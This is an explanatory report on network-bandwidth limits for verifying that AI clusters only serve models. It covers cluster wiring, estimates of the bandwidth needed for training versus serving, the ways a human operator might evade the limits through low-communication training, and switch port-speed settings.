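# Network-configuration limits on AI clusters: port speeds, segmentation and traffic shaping

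## What the limits are for and how an AI cluster is wired

An AI cluster is a large group of servers whose specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), work on shared computations over a network. The chips can train a new AI model or run a finished one for its users (inference). Network-configuration limits are settings in the cluster's switches and network cards that cap the traffic between groups of chips at a low rate. Inference can continue under such a cap, but training a large new model becomes too slow to be worth attempting. Researchers have proposed these limits mainly to verify agreements between governments about AI development, though a national regulator could also apply them to companies.

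The operator, which owns and runs the cluster, wants to prove that its chips serve models and do not train a large new one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, phrases this claim in its *Summary* as "I'm only using these chips for inference". Governments that had banned large training runs would need a way to check it. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) divides the work between the operator (the "prover") and an outside auditor (the "verifier"). The operator reports on its network and vouches that the figures are complete. The auditor sets the threshold, supplies the monitoring tools and checks the results.

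How hard the operator might try to cheat depends on the setting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes a state with ample resources and a motive to break the agreement. Sarbakysh and Moskvin hold their own test to the lower standard of building confidence within a single country.

The claim also doesn't cover all training. Scher and Thiergart target large pre-training runs, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text, because the computing power used in such a run is a rough proxy for risk. An operator could still train a small model inside one group of chips. It might also be able to use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and which consists mostly of inference, or LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the limits may fail in both cases,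 but they tested neither.

### What training and serving send

A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. In each training step, a copy of the model reads a batch of text and makes predictions, and the software then works backward through the model to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each parameter. To train faster, developers run many copies at once on different text. Each copy computes a different gradient, so the copies have to average their gradients before the next step to stay identical. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce. The gradient has one number per parameter, so the exchange is about as large as the model. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, every copy sends about 810 GB and receives as much. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this happens about every six seconds.

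Serving a model requires far less traffic between servers than training it. A request arrives as text, which the software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the reply leaves as more tokens. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Copies of a model that serve different users don't need to exchange data. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran both kinds of work on two connected servers, traffic between the servers averaged about 1 GB/s for training and about 10 KB/s for inference, a ratio of about 100,000 to 1. Their cluster had only four GPUs of an older type, and the models were small enough to fit on one or two of them, so the exact ratio is a poor guide to production clusters, but the reason for the gap applies there too.

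The picture is less tidy inside a single copy. A large model does not fit on one chip, and developers have several ways to spread the work, which they usually combine:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. In training, the groups exchange gradients at every step.
- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on different chips. Each chip passes on its intermediate results, called activations, and in Llama 3.1 405B these amount to 16,384 numbers for every token.
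- Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer, so the chips must combine partial results over and over as a token moves through the model.
- Expert parallelism suits models in which only a few of many sub-networks, the "experts", handle any one token. Different chips hold different experts, and the activations for each token travel to the right chips and back.

Serving also uses the last three, and it can load a network heavily. *AI Inference Fabric Benchmarking* (2026) sets out tests for networks that carry such work. It is a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. It covers sending tokens to experts and transferring the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for text the model has already read. An operator who processes prompts on one set of machines and generates replies on another has to move that cache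 between them.

For this reason the limit cannot apply to every link. The proposals divide the cluster into pods, groups of chips with fast links among themselves and a deliberately slow link, the uplink, to everything else. A pod has to be large enough to hold one copy of the model and serve it efficiently. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from the AI verification company Lucid Computing, allows each pod only the machines, memory and uplink bandwidth needed to serve models up to a fixed size. Tensor and expert parallelism then stay inside the pod, and any transfer of caches must too. Tokens cross the uplink easily. Activations are at least a thousand times larger than the tokens they represent, and a full set of gradients is far larger still, so neither crosses easily.

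Loading a model's weights is one legitimate kind of traffic that doesn't fit this pattern. A pod must load them, hundreds of gigabytes or more, through the same slow uplink before it can serve the model. Any workable limit needs an exception for this transfer, which, unlike the exchange of gradients, is rare and runs in only one direction.

### From chip to building

Whether a setting can enforce such a boundary depends on how the cluster is built. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a reference design for companies that rent out AI computing, describes a current example, the GB300. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, four on each of eighteen trays. Inside the rack, the GPUs communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's proprietary link, through nine dedicated switch trays. Alpha One Index's *AI Networking & Interconnect Specifications*, a secondary compilation, lists NVLink at 1,800 GB/s per GPU on the GB200,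 the very similar preceding model. That figure combines both directions.

Traffic between GPUs in different racks travels over the compute fabric, which NVIDIA calls the cluster interconnect network. In an ordinary training cluster, this fabric carries the gradients. Each GPU connects to it through an 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s) port, which has about a ninth of the GPU's NVLink speed in each direction. The operator can run the fabric on Ethernet, the common standard for data networks, or on InfiniBand, an alternative with very low delay.

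A second network, the front end, connects the trays to the rest of the building and to the outside world. Users' requests arrive over it. In the GB300 design, its heaviest use is storage traffic, such as training data and model weights. Each tray connects to the front end through a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system.

The management network is the slowest, at 1 Gb/s per tray. Administrators use it to configure and manage every device in the building, including the switches that would hold the limits. It is "out of band", meaning it works even when the main networks are down.

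| Network | What it connects | Speed per tray, each way | What can cap it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | The 72 GPUs in a rack | About 3,600 GB/s (GB200 figure) | Nothing in the Ethernet or InfiniBand equipment |
| Compute fabric | GPUs in different racks | 400 GB/s (4 × 800 Gb/s) | Settings in network cards and switches |
| Front end and storage | Trays, storage, the outside world | 50 GB/s (2 × 200 Gb/s) | Settings in DPUs and switches |
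| Management | Control ports of all devices | 0.125 GB/s (1 Gb/s) | Settings in switches |

Network-card and switch settings can therefore limit all traffic that leaves the rack, but not traffic that stays inside it. This matters little if the pod is a whole rack, as in Lucid Computing's example. A smaller pod would be a problem because its GPUs could reach the rest of the rack over NVLink, however tightly the operator had capped their network cards.

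A bandwidth limit has to cover every network that leaves the pod, including the management network. A single management port at 1 Gb/s is a thousand times faster than the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart tentatively suggest as the limit for a whole pod. A GB300 rack has seven network ports on each of its eighteen compute trays, or 126 in total, and according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* the NVLink switch trays have management ports too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that their monitor covered only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each server. A complete monitor would have to cover every physical card and the management network.

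NVIDIA groups up to sixteen racks, or 1,152 GPUs, into what it calls a POD, and the design allows up to 64 PODs, or nearly 74,000 GPUs. NVIDIA's POD is a unit of construction with fast links to its neighbours, and is unrelated to the slow-uplink pods in the verification proposals. A separate core group holds the storage, the control servers and the firewalls between the cluster and outside networks.

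Other clusters are wired differently. In NVIDIA's April 2026 design for eight-GPU servers with its newer Rubin chips, the compute fabric is a separate InfiniBand network, while storage traffic and everyday administration share one set of Ethernet switches. According to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, virtual networks keep storage and administration traffic apart. The management network has its own switches near the servers, but further up it joins the shared Ethernet equipment as another virtual network. Some of the separation between networks therefore depends on settings, so an auditor who sees separate networks on a diagram has to check whether they use separate cables.

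Cankaya warns in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that AI data centers have no standard layout, and that the auditor must cover every path that matters. Physical separation makes this easier because it leaves fewer paths to cover. Engineers often use "north-south" for traffic between the data center and the outside world, and "east-west" or "back end" for traffic among the machines inside. Usage varies, though, and NVIDIA classes storage traffic as north-south while Cankaya classes it as east-west.

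### Where the proposal came from

In 2024 Kulp and colleagues first proposed building the limit into hardware, as a "fixed set" of a small number of chips that leave the factory tightly networked with one another and can't easily be connected to others. Later that year Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chips to networking equipment, so that it could apply to chips already in use. Their main version is a device with a physical switch that allows either about 1 Mb/s or an ordinary 400 Gb/s. The auditor can check the switch's position through inspectors and security cameras, and never needs access to the operator's code, weights or data.

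The AI company Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth as a security measure, Sarbakysh and Moskvin note, so that a thief cannot quickly copy a model's weights out of the data center. Preventing theft and deterring training call for different thresholds. Scher and Thiergart point out that if gradients took ten hours to leave a pod, that might be enough to deter an operator from training, whereas a security team could hardly accept a limit that let someone steal the model in ten hours.

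Working versions followed in 2026. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by Scher, wrote a small program that reads the traffic counters on each server and raises an alarm above a threshold. They estimate that monitors and limiters of this sort would take an engineering team a couple of person-weeks and require no new equipment. They call their version "trivially spoofable" because the operator's own machines do all the measuring and reporting. They report that the engineering firm Amodo separately built a prototype that uses DPUs to limit bandwidth at each server tray. Lucid Computing's design puts a traffic shaper, which delays data above a set rate, on the uplink of each pod. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one side builds a system with such a shaper and a programmable network card, and the other tries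 to break it.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording the traffic instead of restricting it. Taps on every data-carrying wire between the cluster and the outside world would compute a fingerprint of everything that passes, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint for checking. An auditor could learn more this way than from a bandwidth limit, such as which model the operator was serving. However, this requires a trustworthy way to examine sensitive content, while checking a bandwidth limit requires measuring only the amount and rate of traffic.

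These proposals put the limit in different places. Some use settings stored in equipment the cluster already has, which an administrator can enter or erase from a keyboard. A capped port looks the same on camera as one running at full speed. Others use a slow cable or a physical switch, which can be defeated only by sending someone into the building. An ordinary Ethernet cable would be too fast for this, since it typically carries at least 1 Gb/s. A limit inside a chip is the hardest to undo, because the operator would have to tamper with the chip or its built-in software. It is also the furthest from use. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) cites a finding that chip-level enforcement exists largely as policy proposals, with few buildable designs.

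As of December 2026, no law or international agreement appears to require any of these kinds of limits. US export controls use performance thresholds to decide which AI chips are restricted, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls provide no way to verify what a buyer does with the chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that companies could adopt bandwidth limits voluntarily at first, and that regulation could make them compulsory later.

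## How low the limit has to be

A limit on a pod's uplink has to allow the traffic that serving needs but fall far short of what training needs. Scher and Thiergart estimated both for Llama 3.1 405B to reach their tentative limit of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) per pod. Meta released that model in 2024 and it is now well behind the best systems, but Meta published enough about its training to allow these estimates. The figure is an illustration, and they say a real limit would require extensive work with AI developers.

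### The gap between training and serving

For most of Llama's pre-training, each copy of the model occupied 128 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, so Scher and Thiergart take 128 GPUs as the size of a pod. In one training step, a pod reads 131,072 tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, and they assume that each GPU manages 400 trillion operations a second. The time per step is then:

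131,072 × 6 × 405 billion ÷ (128 × 400 trillion) ≈ 6.2 seconds

As a check, they apply this pace to the whole run, which covered 15.6 trillion tokens at about 16 million per step. The run would take 70 days, reasonably close to the 60 or so that Meta reported.

Exchanging 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds requires 131 GB/s in each direction. This is a low estimate because it is for a setup where a central server collects the gradients, averages them and sends back the result. Developers usually pass gradients around a ring of machines instead, which sends more data in total.

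For serving, Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts per second. A pod of 128 GPUs would read about 40,000 per second, or 85 KB/s at 17 bits per token. Writing replies is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs, so about 17 KB/s would leave the pod. Scher and Thiergart use the larger number to be safe, and training needs about 1.5 million times that bandwidth.

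The serving estimate is the less certain of the two because it assumes that each GPU in a pod of 128 serves no more than each GPU in a group of 16, and a larger pod may well be more efficient. With a gap of 1.5 million, an error of ten or even a hundred times wouldn't matter much, but it matters a good deal more once the operator tries to train with less communication.

### Training with less communication

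The figure of 131 GB/s assumes that pods exchange gradients at every step, but they can communicate less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, every pod starts from the same weights and trains alone on its own share of the text for a set number of "inner steps". It then calculates the change in its weights. The pods average these changes, and a second optimizer applies the average to the shared starting weights as if it were a gradient, with some momentum from earlier rounds. Each pod then copies the new weights and starts again. With 100 inner steps, the pods communicate a hundredth as often.

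Developers can also shrink each exchange by rounding the numbers to fewer bits (quantization) or sending only the largest changes (sparsification). The pod records whatever it left out and adds it to the next update, so small changes are eventually sent.

Scher and Thiergart assume that an operator could communicate 100 times less often and send 100 times less data each time. The evidence they had in 2024 came from small models. DiLoCo had matched ordinary training on a 150-million-parameter model with 500 inner steps, and had done slightly worse on a 1.1-billion-parameter model with 125. A separate method had compressed gradients 117-fold, though only in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. They concede that multiplying the two savings gives only a rough estimate.

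On these assumptions, a pod training Llama would exchange 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s in each direction. That is only about 150 times what serving needs. Scher and Thiergart wanted to slow such a run about a hundredfold, so they arrived at a limit of 125 KB/s, which is about 50 percent above what they think serving requires.

A limit that slows training a hundredfold would remove almost all the benefit of connecting pods. Llama's 16 million tokens per step would occupy about 120 pods. Under the limit, those pods would need about 20 years to complete the training, while a single pod with no outside communication would need about 23 years.

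However, that result is sensitive to the number of inner steps. The table extends the calculation to DiLoCo's 500 steps and to looser limits, including the 1 Gb/s per rack in Lucid Computing's design. The calculation assumes that the pods communicate while they compute and that the model learns as well as in ordinary training.

| Limit per pod, each way | Exchange every 100 steps | Exchange every 500 steps |
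|---|---|---|
| 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) | About 20 years | About 4 years |
| 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) | About 2.5 years | About 6 months |
| 125 MB/s (1 Gb/s) | About 70 days | About 70 days |

The second assumption favors the operator. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that training with DiLoCo on eight groups of chips instead of one is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates to a factor of six for 10,000 groups. The same extrapolation gives a factor of about 2.6 for 120 pods, which would turn the six months in the table into about 15. But a government worried about a secret training run would probably not accept a limit that only delays it by a year, and a 1 Gb/s limit does not delay it.

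### What recent training runs needed

Since 2024, researchers have trained much larger models this way, mostly so that people could pool chips over the internet. The largest such run published as of March 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then sent only 64 of every 4,096 values. Each value sent took two bits, plus twelve for its position, which made the exchange 146 times smaller than full 32-bit gradients. Communication took 70 seconds per round on links of 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down, so the GPUs were busy about 94 percent of the time.

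The reported figures are slightly inconsistent. At that compression, an upload would be about 2 GB and take more than two minutes at 110 Mb/s. On either reading, the average upload rate over a whole round was roughly 1 MB/s.

The finished model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1 to Llama's 65.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 80.6 to Llama's 84.3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Llama 2 70B is weak by 2026 standards, but the result shows that heavy compression and infrequent exchange work together in pre-training at 72 billion parameters, something Scher and Thiergart had to assume.

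A 1 MB/s limit would still slow some operators training a 72-billion-parameter model. The size of an exchange depends on the model, while the time between exchanges depends on how fast the pod computes. With the same batch size, a pod with sixteen times as many GPUs would finish its 30 steps in about a sixteenth of the time, so it would need about sixteen times the bandwidth. A limit therefore has to be set for a particular pod size, and an auditor who allows smaller pods also has to lower the limit on each of them.

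*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), from Google, presents a method designed mainly to keep a run going when chips fail. It splits the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step while training continues. The method used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. A five-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 with ordinary training. The method also did about as well as ordinary training at nine billion parameters.

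A hundredfold saving would still leave traffic far above 125 KB/s. How the traffic is spread over time matters more to an auditor. The original DiLoCo sends nothing for a long time and then sends everything in a burst, whereas exchanging fragments produces a steady, low-rate flow. An alarm that looks for bursts could miss that flow, but a hard limit or a count of total bytes would not depend on how the traffic is spread.

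*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning from Ramiah and colleagues that the value of networking restrictions is "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can be done with two orders of magnitude less bandwidth. This is a good argument against restrictions that only deny an operator the fastest data-center links, but it is weaker against the 125 KB/s limit, because Scher and Thiergart had already allowed for a reduction of four orders of magnitude in the bandwidth needed.

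Epoch AI is more optimistic about low-communication training and concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit its scale soon. It expects the main obstacle to be gathering enough chips, since the largest internet training runs it surveyed used about a thousandth of the computing power used for leading models. The operator of a large AI cluster doesn't face that obstacle, because it already has the chips. But Epoch AI's conclusion assumes home connections with typical upload speeds of 60 Mb/s, which is sixty times the limit. Nobody has published a large pre-training run over 1 Mb/s links. The limit is probably low enough for now, but the size of the margin depends on research that nobody can predict.

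### Splitting one model across pods

An operator could also use pipeline parallelism to split one very large model across many pods, so that only activations and their gradients would cross the uplinks. Scher and Thiergart checked this case separately.

They imagine an operator who claims to be serving users from 128 pods of 128 H100s but is actually training a model 128 times as deep as Llama, with a slice of its layers in each pod. They assume the model has only 5,000 activations per token, about a third of Llama's number, which makes the cheating easier. At 16 bits per activation, 125 KB/s is enough to send the activations for 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing them a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250. Llama's training processed about 2.6 million tokens per second, roughly 2,000 times the compressed rate.

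The comparison exaggerates the slowdown, because the larger model needs far more computation per token. If every pod held a slice of the model as big as all of Llama, its chips could process at most about 21,000 tokens per second, so the limit would slow them about 17-fold. The conclusion still holds, because at 1,250 tokens per second a model of some 50 trillion parameters would train on only about 39 billion tokens in a year. Llama, which is less than a hundredth of the size, was trained on 15.6 trillion.

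Hundredfold compression of activations was a guess in 2024. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis Research has since compressed activations by up to a hundred times and trained an eight-billion-parameter model that way. Pipeline training also needs less communication relative to computation as models grow, because widening a layer increases communication in proportion to the width but computation by its square. So whether the limit is low enough needs to be checked again as models change, and a given limit would slow training less if someone found a way to compress activations another ten or a hundred times.

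### Measurements on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran their tests, published in July 2026, on two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, joined by a 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) Ethernet link. Each server had two A100 GPUs and stood in for a pod.

For training, they used all four GPUs to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, for 400 steps, and a 3.7-billion-parameter version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, on web text. For serving, they used Llama 2 70B to answer written instructions in up to 1,024 tokens, Stable Diffusion XL to generate 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images from captions, and Wan2.2 to generate video clips of about five seconds.

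| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Text | About 10 KB/s on average |
| Images | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Video | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo | Almost nothing, then bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |

Video needed less communication than images because each clip took so long to compute. Training needed more communication than exchanging gradients alone would, because the software had split the model's weights among all four GPUs to save memory. The servers therefore also had to send each other weights at every step. An operator trying to limit traffic would not split the weights this way.

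In the DiLoCo run, which was the attempt at evasion, each server trained Llama 3.1 8B by itself for 500 steps before exchanging updates, and total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Sarbakysh and Moskvin had set one alert for sustained traffic above 1 MB/s and another for more than 2 GB in an hour. The bursts of traffic from the exchanges were far above the first threshold and triggered that alert.

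The experiment detected a rather clumsy evader, but it did not show that a limit prevents the training. The paper claims that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep a forbidden run from finishing in a reasonable time, but it reports no run under an enforced limit, and its own numbers suggest otherwise for DiLoCo. At 1 MB/s, ten terabytes would take about 116 days to transfer, while DiLoCo's hundred gigabytes would take about 28 hours. An operator who spread the exchanges out to stay below 1 MB/s would not trigger the first alert, and could also avoid the hourly alert by taking about 50 hours.

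The implication for large models is less clear. A hundred gigabytes is about six copies of an eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. One uncompressed copy of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than nine days to cross the same link. Pre-training it with an exchange every 500 steps would require nearly 2,000 such transfers, which would take about 50 years. Compressing each exchange a hundredfold reduces that to the six months in the earlier table. Whether a 1 MB/s limit would stop a large run therefore depends on whether such compression works for a model that large with 500 inner steps. We can't tell from the four-GPU experiment. Covenant-72B is better evidence, but it used only 30 inner steps.

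The newer limit of 1 MB/s is only eight times the earlier limit of 125 KB/s, but it is about 500 times looser per GPU. Sarbakysh and Moskvin applied 1 MB/s to a server with two GPUs, while Scher and Thiergart applied 125 KB/s to a pod of 128.

### Serving needs have grown

Chips and software now serve tokens much faster than they did when Meta measured Llama. For DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, Sarbakysh and Moskvin use a rate of up to about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At that rate and two bytes per token, a rack of 72 GPUs would send or receive about 1.4 MB/s, which is eleven times the 125 KB/s limit. It also exceeds Sarbakysh and Moskvin's hard limit of 1 MB/s and the range of 1 to 10 Mb/s (125 KB/s to 1.25 MB/s) they propose as a starting point for negotiation.

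The bandwidth needed for training has not grown to match. They estimate that the gradients for DeepSeek-R1 take up 1.34 TB per step and that a step takes roughly ten seconds, which works out to about 134 GB/s each way, almost the same as for Llama. With the ten-thousandfold saving that Scher and Thiergart allow for, the need drops to 13.4 MB/s. The gap between serving and low-communication training is then about tenfold, so no limit between the two could slow training a hundredfold. Both estimates are rough, especially the step time, which could be several times too long or too short.

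Compressing the text would restore much of the gap. Scher and Thiergart think ordinary text would probably shrink to less than one bit per token, which would bring the rack's 1.4 MB/s below 90 KB/s. Somebody would have to build the compression into the serving software at both ends of the uplink. The alternative is to raise the limit for fast pods, but any increase an operator negotiates for serving could also be used for training.

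Image generation is harder to accommodate than text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that image and video generation is compatible with the limits. This held in their tests, but they requested only one image every two seconds from four GPUs. If a rack of 72 GPUs generated images at the same rate per GPU, its traffic would peak at around 13 MB/s, as much as low-communication training of Llama needs. Newer GPUs would generate images faster. Scher and Thiergart had worried about this, and suggest confining most pods to text and giving the few that produce images or video additional oversight.

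They also suggest separate limits for each direction, matched to the pod's declared use. A pod that processes images but outputs only text needs a high limit on incoming traffic and a very low one on outgoing traffic. DiLoCo needs capacity in both directions, because each pod has to send its own update and receive the average. A pod that spends most of its time generating long replies needs little capacity in either direction.

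### Training that fits inside a pod

No uplink limit affects training that stays within one pod. At the speed Scher and Thiergart assume, a pod of 128 H100s performs about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is a lot of training, even though it is about 4% of what Llama 3.1 405B took.

Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an openly documented model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters per token and trains on 18 trillion tokens. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the plan was to use eleven GB200 racks of 72 GPUs for about three months, totalling roughly 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. At that pace, one rack would need nearly three years. But Covenant-72B took only about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, estimated from its size and the amount of training text, and one rack could finish a run of that size in about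 six months. The operator wouldn't need DiLoCo, compression or any traffic between racks.

How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. If it forbids only the largest training runs, those of roughly 10²⁵ operations or more, a rack-sized pod is too small to be a threat by itself. That becomes less true as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. An operator could also run hundreds of small experiments, each on its own pod, and the results might help it train a better model later, somewhere else.

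Smaller pods would leave less room, but they also serve models less efficiently, and a pod has to be large enough to hold the model. Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per parameter, for example, does not fit on eight H100s. Scher and Thiergart estimate that around ten chips could hold one of the best models of 2024, but that larger pods, perhaps up to 128 chips, would make serving considerably more efficient.

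### Fine-tuning a few weights

LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, so only the gradients for the added weights have to be exchanged. If these weights numbered a thousandth of Llama's parameters, each exchange would be 810 MB and would take nearly two hours at 125 KB/s. If the savings from DiLoCo and compression also applied, the average data rate would fall to about 13 KB/s, well under the limit.

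In practice, most LoRA fine-tuning fits in one pod, so an operator would seldom need to spread it across several. LoRA usually adapts an already trained model, so it is a smaller concern than pre-training under an agreement that targets large runs. Pre-training from scratch with LoRA-like methods would be a bigger problem. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list that as an open question.

### Reinforcement learning

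Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning to improve their models, and it suits a cluster of isolated pods uncomfortably well. The model makes many attempts at a task such as a mathematics problem, software scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. One set of machines commonly generates the attempts while another, the trainer, updates the weights. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model over the internet in a run called INTELLECT-2. The generating machines used four times as much computing power as the trainer, according to Epoch AI.

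An operator could put the trainer in one pod and have all the others generate attempts. Those pods would be doing inference, so their traffic would mostly look like inference. The attempts would reach the trainer as ordinary tokens. The only unusual traffic would be the new weights that the trainer occasionally sends back so that the attempts come from a reasonably current model.

Sending the full weights of a 671-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take about four months over a 125 KB/s uplink. But Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of the weights used by the generating machines stay exactly the same after a training step. The trainer stores each weight with 32 bits, but the generating machines use a 16-bit format in which a change is lost to rounding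 unless it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's value. Reinforcement learning uses very small steps because larger ones make it unstable, so most changes have no effect on the 16-bit weights until enough of them add up. The trainer can therefore send only the 16-bit weights that changed, and the other machines can reconstruct its 16-bit model exactly. For a seven-billion-parameter model, this reduced an update from 14 GB to 140 MB, which would take 19 minutes to send at 125 KB/s.

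The pattern holds for much larger models. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured it on four models of up to 671 billion parameters. For the largest, an update shrank from 1,342 GB to about 31 GB, and the paper estimates that further lossless compression could nearly halve this. In a 500-step test on a 30-billion-parameter model, scores were practically the same as with full updates. Sending 31 GB takes 8.6 hours at 1 MB/s and 2.9 days at 125 KB/s.

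Not every step needs an update, because the attempts can come from a slightly outdated model. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommendation of up to eight steps between updates, and in their tests more than 98 percent of the weights still looked the same over that interval. If a 671-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, a run of 400 steps, the length of theirs, would need 50 updates of at most about 80 GB each. Sending them all would take 47 days at 1 MB/s or about a year at 125 KB/s, and compression would cut both times by almost half. This is an extrapolation from models of seven billion parameters or less, and a serious run might need many more steps. Hu and colleagues also worked with far faster networks, the slowest of which carried about 23 GB/s per server. Still, a 1 MB/s limit looks too loose to rule out reinforcement learning on a very large model, and a 125 KB/s limit seems likely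 to slow it severely without preventing it.

The trainer has to fit in one pod for this to work, because if it spanned several, the pods would have to exchange larger updates with one another. Miahi and Belilovsky combined DiLoCo with their rounding trick and reduced this traffic more than a hundredfold compared with ordinary training. Even so, an exchange for the seven-billion-parameter model was 1.77 GB, which would take nearly four hours to send at 125 KB/s.

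The limit on the trainer's own uplink also helps the auditor, because all the attempts have to come in through that uplink. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a pod writing at full speed produces 17 KB/s of tokens, so a trainer behind a 125 KB/s limit could take in the output of only about seven pods. The operator could fit in more pods by compressing the text or discarding attempts before they reach the trainer. INTELLECT-2 already discarded groups of attempts that had all scored the same, because the model learns nothing from them. The operator would also need a server without a strict limit to copy the trainer's updates to every pod, since the trainer's uplink could not send each pod its own copy in a reasonable time.

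Any exception that lets pods load new models at high speed would make all of this much easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the uplink about once every 48 hours, and each opening could deliver a complete set of new weights. An auditor would have to determine whether a pod is loading a different model or the next version of one the operator is still training.

They also raise a more distant possibility. Developers increasingly have models write text for other models to learn from, and producing that text might one day take most of the computing used in training. The pods would then produce the text at normal speed under the limit, and the operator could carry it to a much smaller training cluster.

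## Capping port speeds

The simplest way to limit a network is to run its ports at low speed. A port is the socket where a cable plugs into a network card or switch, and its speed is the data rate that both ends of the link use. Vendors offer only a few speeds, and nearly all are far too fast to slow low-communication training. Port settings are therefore more useful for disabling links than for slowing them.

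### How a link gets its speed

A fast link consists of several slower lanes running in parallel. The port's speed is the number of lanes times the rate of each. NVIDIA's SN5600, an Ethernet switch with 64 ports of 800 Gb/s, uses eight lanes of 100 Gb/s per port. The signal on each lane runs about 6 percent faster than 100 Gb/s, mostly to make room for error correction. A port can slow down by using fewer lanes or by signalling more slowly on each one.

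In auto-negotiation, the devices at the two ends of a copper cable exchange lists of the speeds they support and choose the fastest one they share. NVIDIA's *Switch Port Attributes*, a manual page for the switch operating system Cumulus Linux, describes two ways to override this. If the administrator sets a speed and leaves negotiation on, the switch offers only that speed to the other end. If the administrator turns negotiation off, the switch uses the set speed without announcing it, and someone has to configure the other end to match. In versions up to 5.13, the command for setting a speed also turned negotiation off, but from 5.14 the same command leaves it on, so an auditor needs to know the software version as well as the setting.

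Both ends of a link must run at the same speed, so a cap at either end limits it. A cap on the switch port still holds if someone reconfigures the server.

An InfiniBand port's speed is also the number of lanes multiplied by the rate per lane, which depends on the generation: 25 Gb/s for EDR, 50 for HDR, 100 for NDR and 200 for XDR. Administrators can set the speed and the number of lanes separately with the tool documented in *ibportstate(8)* (Rosenstock, 2013). The change takes effect only when the link renegotiates, so a port may continue at full speed after an administrator lowers its setting. Someone with access to a server can also change the state of the port on its network card without notifying the subnet manager, the program that configures an InfiniBand network.

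The same tools can shut a port completely. On Cumulus Linux, this takes one setting and a command to apply it. Shutting a port on a network card can fail, however. The reasons NVIDIA lists include a card shared by several servers and a separate setting that keeps the link up. An auditor should therefore check that the port is down.

### The speeds on offer

The table gives the Ethernet speeds of some current equipment and what 128 ports would carry in each direction at the lowest of them.

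| Device | Ethernet speeds per port (Gb/s) | 128 ports at the lowest speed |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA ConnectX-7 card | 1, 10, 25, 40, 50, 100, 200, 400 | 16 GB/s |
| NVIDIA ConnectX-8 card | 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 | 400 GB/s |
| NVIDIA ConnectX-9 card, 800 Gb/s model | 100, 200, 400, 800 | 1,600 GB/s |
| NVIDIA SN5600 switch | 10, 25, 40, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 | 160 GB/s |
| Cisco Nexus 9364E-SG2 switch | 100, 200, 400, 800 | 1,600 GB/s |

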